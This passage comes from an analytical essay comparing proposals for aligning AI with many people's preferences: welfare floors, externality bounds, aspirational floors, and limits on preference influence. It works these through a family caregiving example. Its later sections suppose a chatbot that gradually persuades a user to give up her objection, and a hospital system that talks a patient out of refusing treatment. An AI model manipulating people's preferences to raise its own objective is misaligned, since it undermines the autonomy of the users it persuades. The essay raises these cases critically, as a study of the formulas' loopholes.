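Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, keep the sum of preferences but add constraints. They consider a system that repeatedly chooses between two options. The welfare that person n gets from the system is

Uₙ = the average of dₙ × (p − ½)

where dₙ is how much more the person values the first option than the second, p is the probability that the system chooses the first, and the average covers all the choices the system faces. A system that always tosses a coin gives everyone a welfare of 0.

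They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of certain features of the options. A single list of numbers, which they call the system's *impact*, then determines everybody's welfare. Because each person's welfare is linear in those numbers, a designer can limit anyone's losses and still find the best system by standard methods.

A *welfare floor* requires that Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person, where the designer chooses each bₙ. Without floors, the system maximises Σ wₙUₙ, where wₙ is the weight given to person n. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best system with floors also maximises

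Σ (wₙ + ηₙ)Uₙ

where ηₙ is never negative and is above 0 only for people whose welfare is exactly at their floor. So the system gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it.

An *externality bound* limits how much accommodating any one person can reduce other people's welfare. For each person, the average welfare of everyone else must not fall more than a set amount below a reference level. When the bound takes effect for someone, that person's weight falls relative to everyone else's.

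Suppose a chatbot's advice affects only the brother, the sister and their father, and we give each of them a weight of 1. The chatbot must choose whether to tell the brother to stop doing nights or ask him who will take over, and whether to advise him to pay towards a carer or not. For each choice, the figures show how much more each person values the first option than the second.

| Question | Brother | Sister | Father | Total |
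|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell him to stop doing nights | +8 | −4 | −2 | +2 |
| Advise him to pay for a carer | −2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Both totals are positive, so a chatbot that maximises the sum always tells him to stop and always advises him to pay. The sister's welfare over the two questions adds up to −4 × ½ + 2 × ½ = −1.

Now suppose everyone has a floor of 0. The advice to pay is worth 1 to the sister, so she can lose at most 1 on the first question. At that limit, 4 × (p − ½) = 1, so 75 percent of the time the chatbot tells her brother to stop. Her weight rises from 1 to 1.5, which makes the weighted total for the first question 8 − 1.5 × 4 − 2 = 0. The two answers then score equally, and the floor determines how often the chatbot gives each.

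For the externality bound, we use the coin-tossing system as the reference and allow no shortfall. Under the highest total, the sister and father together have −1, so the bound takes effect for the brother. The sister and father gain 2 from the advice to pay, so they can lose at most 2 on the first question. That gives 6 × (p − ½) = 2, or p of about 83 percent. The brother's weight stays at 1, while his sister's and father's weights rise to 4/3.

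Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary training on pooled ratings has the same average effect on welfare as picking a random rater for each question and answering as that rater would. The first two rows of the table apply this result to raters who always choose the answer they prefer.

| Rule | Told to stop | Told to pay | Brother | Sister | Father | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
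| Ordinary training, only the brother rates | 100% | 0% | 5 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Ordinary training, all three rate | 33% | 67% | −1.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Highest total | 100% | 100% | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Welfare floor | 75% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Externality bound | 83% | 100% | 1.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

The sister does best when all three rate the answers, because the result of ordinary training then depends on how many people object and very little on how strongly her brother feels. If only people like her brother rate them, she does worse than under any other rule. The externality bound still leaves her slightly worse off than coin tossing would, because her father's gain offsets her loss.

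Even the floor is much weaker than a veto. The chatbot still tells her brother to stop three times out of four, and compensates her with the advice about a carer. Similarly, a hospital's system could give Malette blood and still keep her above her floor by treating her especially well in other ways. Wojtowicz and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantees cover only the preferences the features capture, which might not include her religious ones.

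If the only question is whether to hurt the victim of the 101 onlookers, a system can respect a floor of 0 for everyone only by tossing a coin. Hurting her more than half the time puts her below her floor, and hurting her less than half the time puts the onlookers below theirs. The externality bound protects her even less. If we leave out any one onlooker, the other hundred have preferences of strength 1 each, which exactly balance the victim's 100. No single onlooker breaches the bound, so the system hurts her. A designer could protect her by raising her floor and lowering theirs, but would first have to decide that her preference deserves protection and theirs do not.

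The sister also has a reason to exaggerate. If she claims that her loss on the first question is 8 instead of 4, the best way to meet both her floor and her brother's is to tell him to stop only 62.5 percent of the time, and her true welfare rises from 0 to 0.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues identify some rules that give nobody a reason to lie, such as letting a randomly chosen person decide, but they do not guarantee a floor.

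Another constraint allows individual losses in proportion to the social gain. If γ is a person's *public spirit*, then (1 − γ) times their loss must not exceed γ times the average gain. Under the option with the highest total, the sister loses 1 and the three of them gain ⅔ on average, so the constraint allows her loss if her γ is at least 0.6. This is a little like her agreeing to make a sacrifice, but the designer sets her γ.

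Wojtowicz and colleagues tested these rules on people's recorded choices, including those of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies. Some people in that dataset fared worse than if a coin toss had decided, whether the system maximised total welfare, learned from pooled ratings or followed a randomly chosen person. The floors prevented this, but average welfare fell, mainly because meeting a few people's floors took a lot of welfare from others. By the paper's measure of externalities, these people's participation makes everyone else much worse off, so a victim who gets protection can appear to be the one causing harm.

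In another dataset, respondents said which of two patients should receive a kidney. The calculation includes only the respondents' welfare, so a floor would protect respondents whose opinions the system overrides, but not the patients. Most of these preferences are presumably what Ronald Dworkin called external, since they concern what somebody else gets.

### A floor that preferences cannot lower

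Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose a different kind of floor, which does not depend on anyone's preferences. An AI system should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Better results cannot justify breaking a constraint. A medical assistant may not exaggerate a drug's benefits, even if false confidence would make a patient more likely to take it. A system may help write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. Above this floor, Kazeev and Phan want AI systems to adapt to different cultures and values.

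Kazeev and Phan share Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' rejection of preference matching but object to the contractualist alternative. If the people negotiating the norms have bad values, the norms they agree on may reflect those values. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF estimates that roughly 30 percent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and that roughly 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. In some countries most adults hold this view, and a negotiation among parents there might well allow a chatbot to recommend hitting children.

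A follower of Scanlon can answer that the test is whether anyone could *reasonably* reject the norm, and a child has a strong reason to reject this one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can give this answer less easily, to the extent that they want the people affected to actually negotiate and agree on the norms. Young children are unlikely to take part, so someone would have to speak for them, and the adults would have to accept that person's objections as reasonable.

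Kazeev and Phan's floor may not protect the child much better. They count more than 130 jurisdictions where physical punishment at home is lawful. Accuracy would require a chatbot to correctly report the evidence about damage to children's development and mental health. But competence depends on the user's goal, and the user is the parent. If a parent knows the evidence and still wants obedience above all, the floor alone does not clearly rule out helping. Kazeev and Phan say that safety limits on lawful but harmful answers would remain, but these limits are additions to the floor.

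The floor gives the sister some help. An honest chatbot would not tell her brother that he has done enough just because he wants to hear it. But it could accurately tell him that he has no legal duty to do nights, then competently help him stop.

Some critics think the floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part can be checked against something other than popular opinion. Accuracy, for example, can be checked against reality, and competence against outcomes. They think values such as gender roles have no such benchmark. This is a reasonable defence of accuracy, but it makes it difficult to add a rule against harming people who object. If such a rule has no outside benchmark, it can qualify for the floor only if a benchmark is not required.

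### Removing an objection by changing the person

So far we have taken the sister's preferences as fixed. Suppose the same chatbot, talking to her every evening, gradually persuades her that caring for her father alone is her calling. The figure for her loss on the first question falls from 4 to 0. The chatbot can now always tell her brother to stop and to pay, which gives him 3, her 1 and their father 0. Every floor is met, nobody breaches the externality bound, and the total is 4, higher than in any row of the table. If the chatbot maximises the total and can predict the effects of its conversations, it has a reason to change her mind. If the family then negotiated a norm, she would probably agree to it.

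AI systems can change people's minds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4, given basic demographic information, was more persuasive than humans 64.4 percent of the time. It also cites a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Most people would welcome the second result, so a ban on all influence would be too broad.

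Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting influence instead. They compare a person's preferences under the system's policy, π, with what they would have been under a baseline policy, π₀. The gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

where θₜ represents the person's preferences at that time, E is the average over the ways things might go, and d measures the distance between the two averages. The gap must never exceed a maximum, δ, and the sum of the gaps over time must stay within a budget, B.

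If the sister's objection would have stayed at 4 without the chatbot and δ is 1, the chatbot is not allowed to reduce it below 3. With her floor still at 0, it could then tell her brother to stop 83 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent before. Influencing her would still benefit the chatbot, but by less. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far her preferences have moved, regardless of how long that took. A lasting change counts against the budget again in every period, so the budget is stricter than it looks.

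Comparing averages also leaves a loophole. Suppose a conversation is equally likely to remove the sister's objection or double it to 8. Her expected objection is still 4, so the formula may show no influence, even though her preferences are certain to change a great deal.

Kanwal and Tran also require *reflective endorsement*: the person, looking back at the end, should not be too dissatisfied with how things went. This does little to stop a system from changing her so that she no longer objects, because the more completely it changes her, the more likely she is to approve. They also discuss a stricter test, which they attribute to Carroll and colleagues. It accepts a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Under this test, the sister's original preferences would still count against the chatbot's persuasion. But Kanwal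 and Tran think the test would often recommend doing nothing, since doing nothing always passes.

We could instead average her preferences over time. Tomašev and colleagues mention Richard Pettigrew's view that a person's choices should reflect a weighted combination of the values of her past, present and future selves. If the sister's objection is 4 before the conversations and 0 afterwards, equal weights give 2. Her floor then no longer restricts the chatbot, because the advice to pay makes up for her loss exactly. The chatbot would still benefit from having changed her, unless we refused to count the preferences it had created.

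Trying to keep people's preferences as they are is not neutral either. Tomašev and colleagues warn of *value lock-in*, in which an assistant holds people to values they would otherwise have outgrown. In their mathematical model, an assistant draws its user towards its record of her past values with strength α, while experience draws her towards the values that work best in her surroundings with strength w. If we leave out friends and random changes, and the assistant never updates its record, she settles at

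V = (αM + wE) / (α + w)

where M is the assistant's record and E is the set of values that suits her surroundings.

The woman whose family punished her for wanting things can be placed on a scale from 0, wanting nothing for herself, to 1, wanting things as freely as other people do. She now lives among people who would be glad to see her at 1, but her assistant learned her values when she was at 0. If α is 0.4 and w is 0.1, she settles at 0.2, held back by an assistant that never tried to persuade her of anything. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as their users' values change. That would help her, but an assistant that adapts to every change would also accept the sister's new calling.

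The woman's case is also difficult for Kanwal and Tran. If the baseline is what she would want without intervention, it includes the effects of her punishment, and an assistant that encouraged her to want more for herself would use up its budget. They admit that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination or violence, and that intervention may be needed to preserve their agency. They also allow other baselines, such as a human tutor's influence in education.

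A designer could set the baseline at what she would have wanted if nobody had punished her. This might let the assistant encourage her, though nobody knows exactly what she would have wanted. But a doctor who thought Malette's religion had distorted her values could choose a baseline in the same way. A hospital's system could then spend weeks talking Malette out of her refusal, and the formula would count this as bringing her closer to the preferences she should have had.
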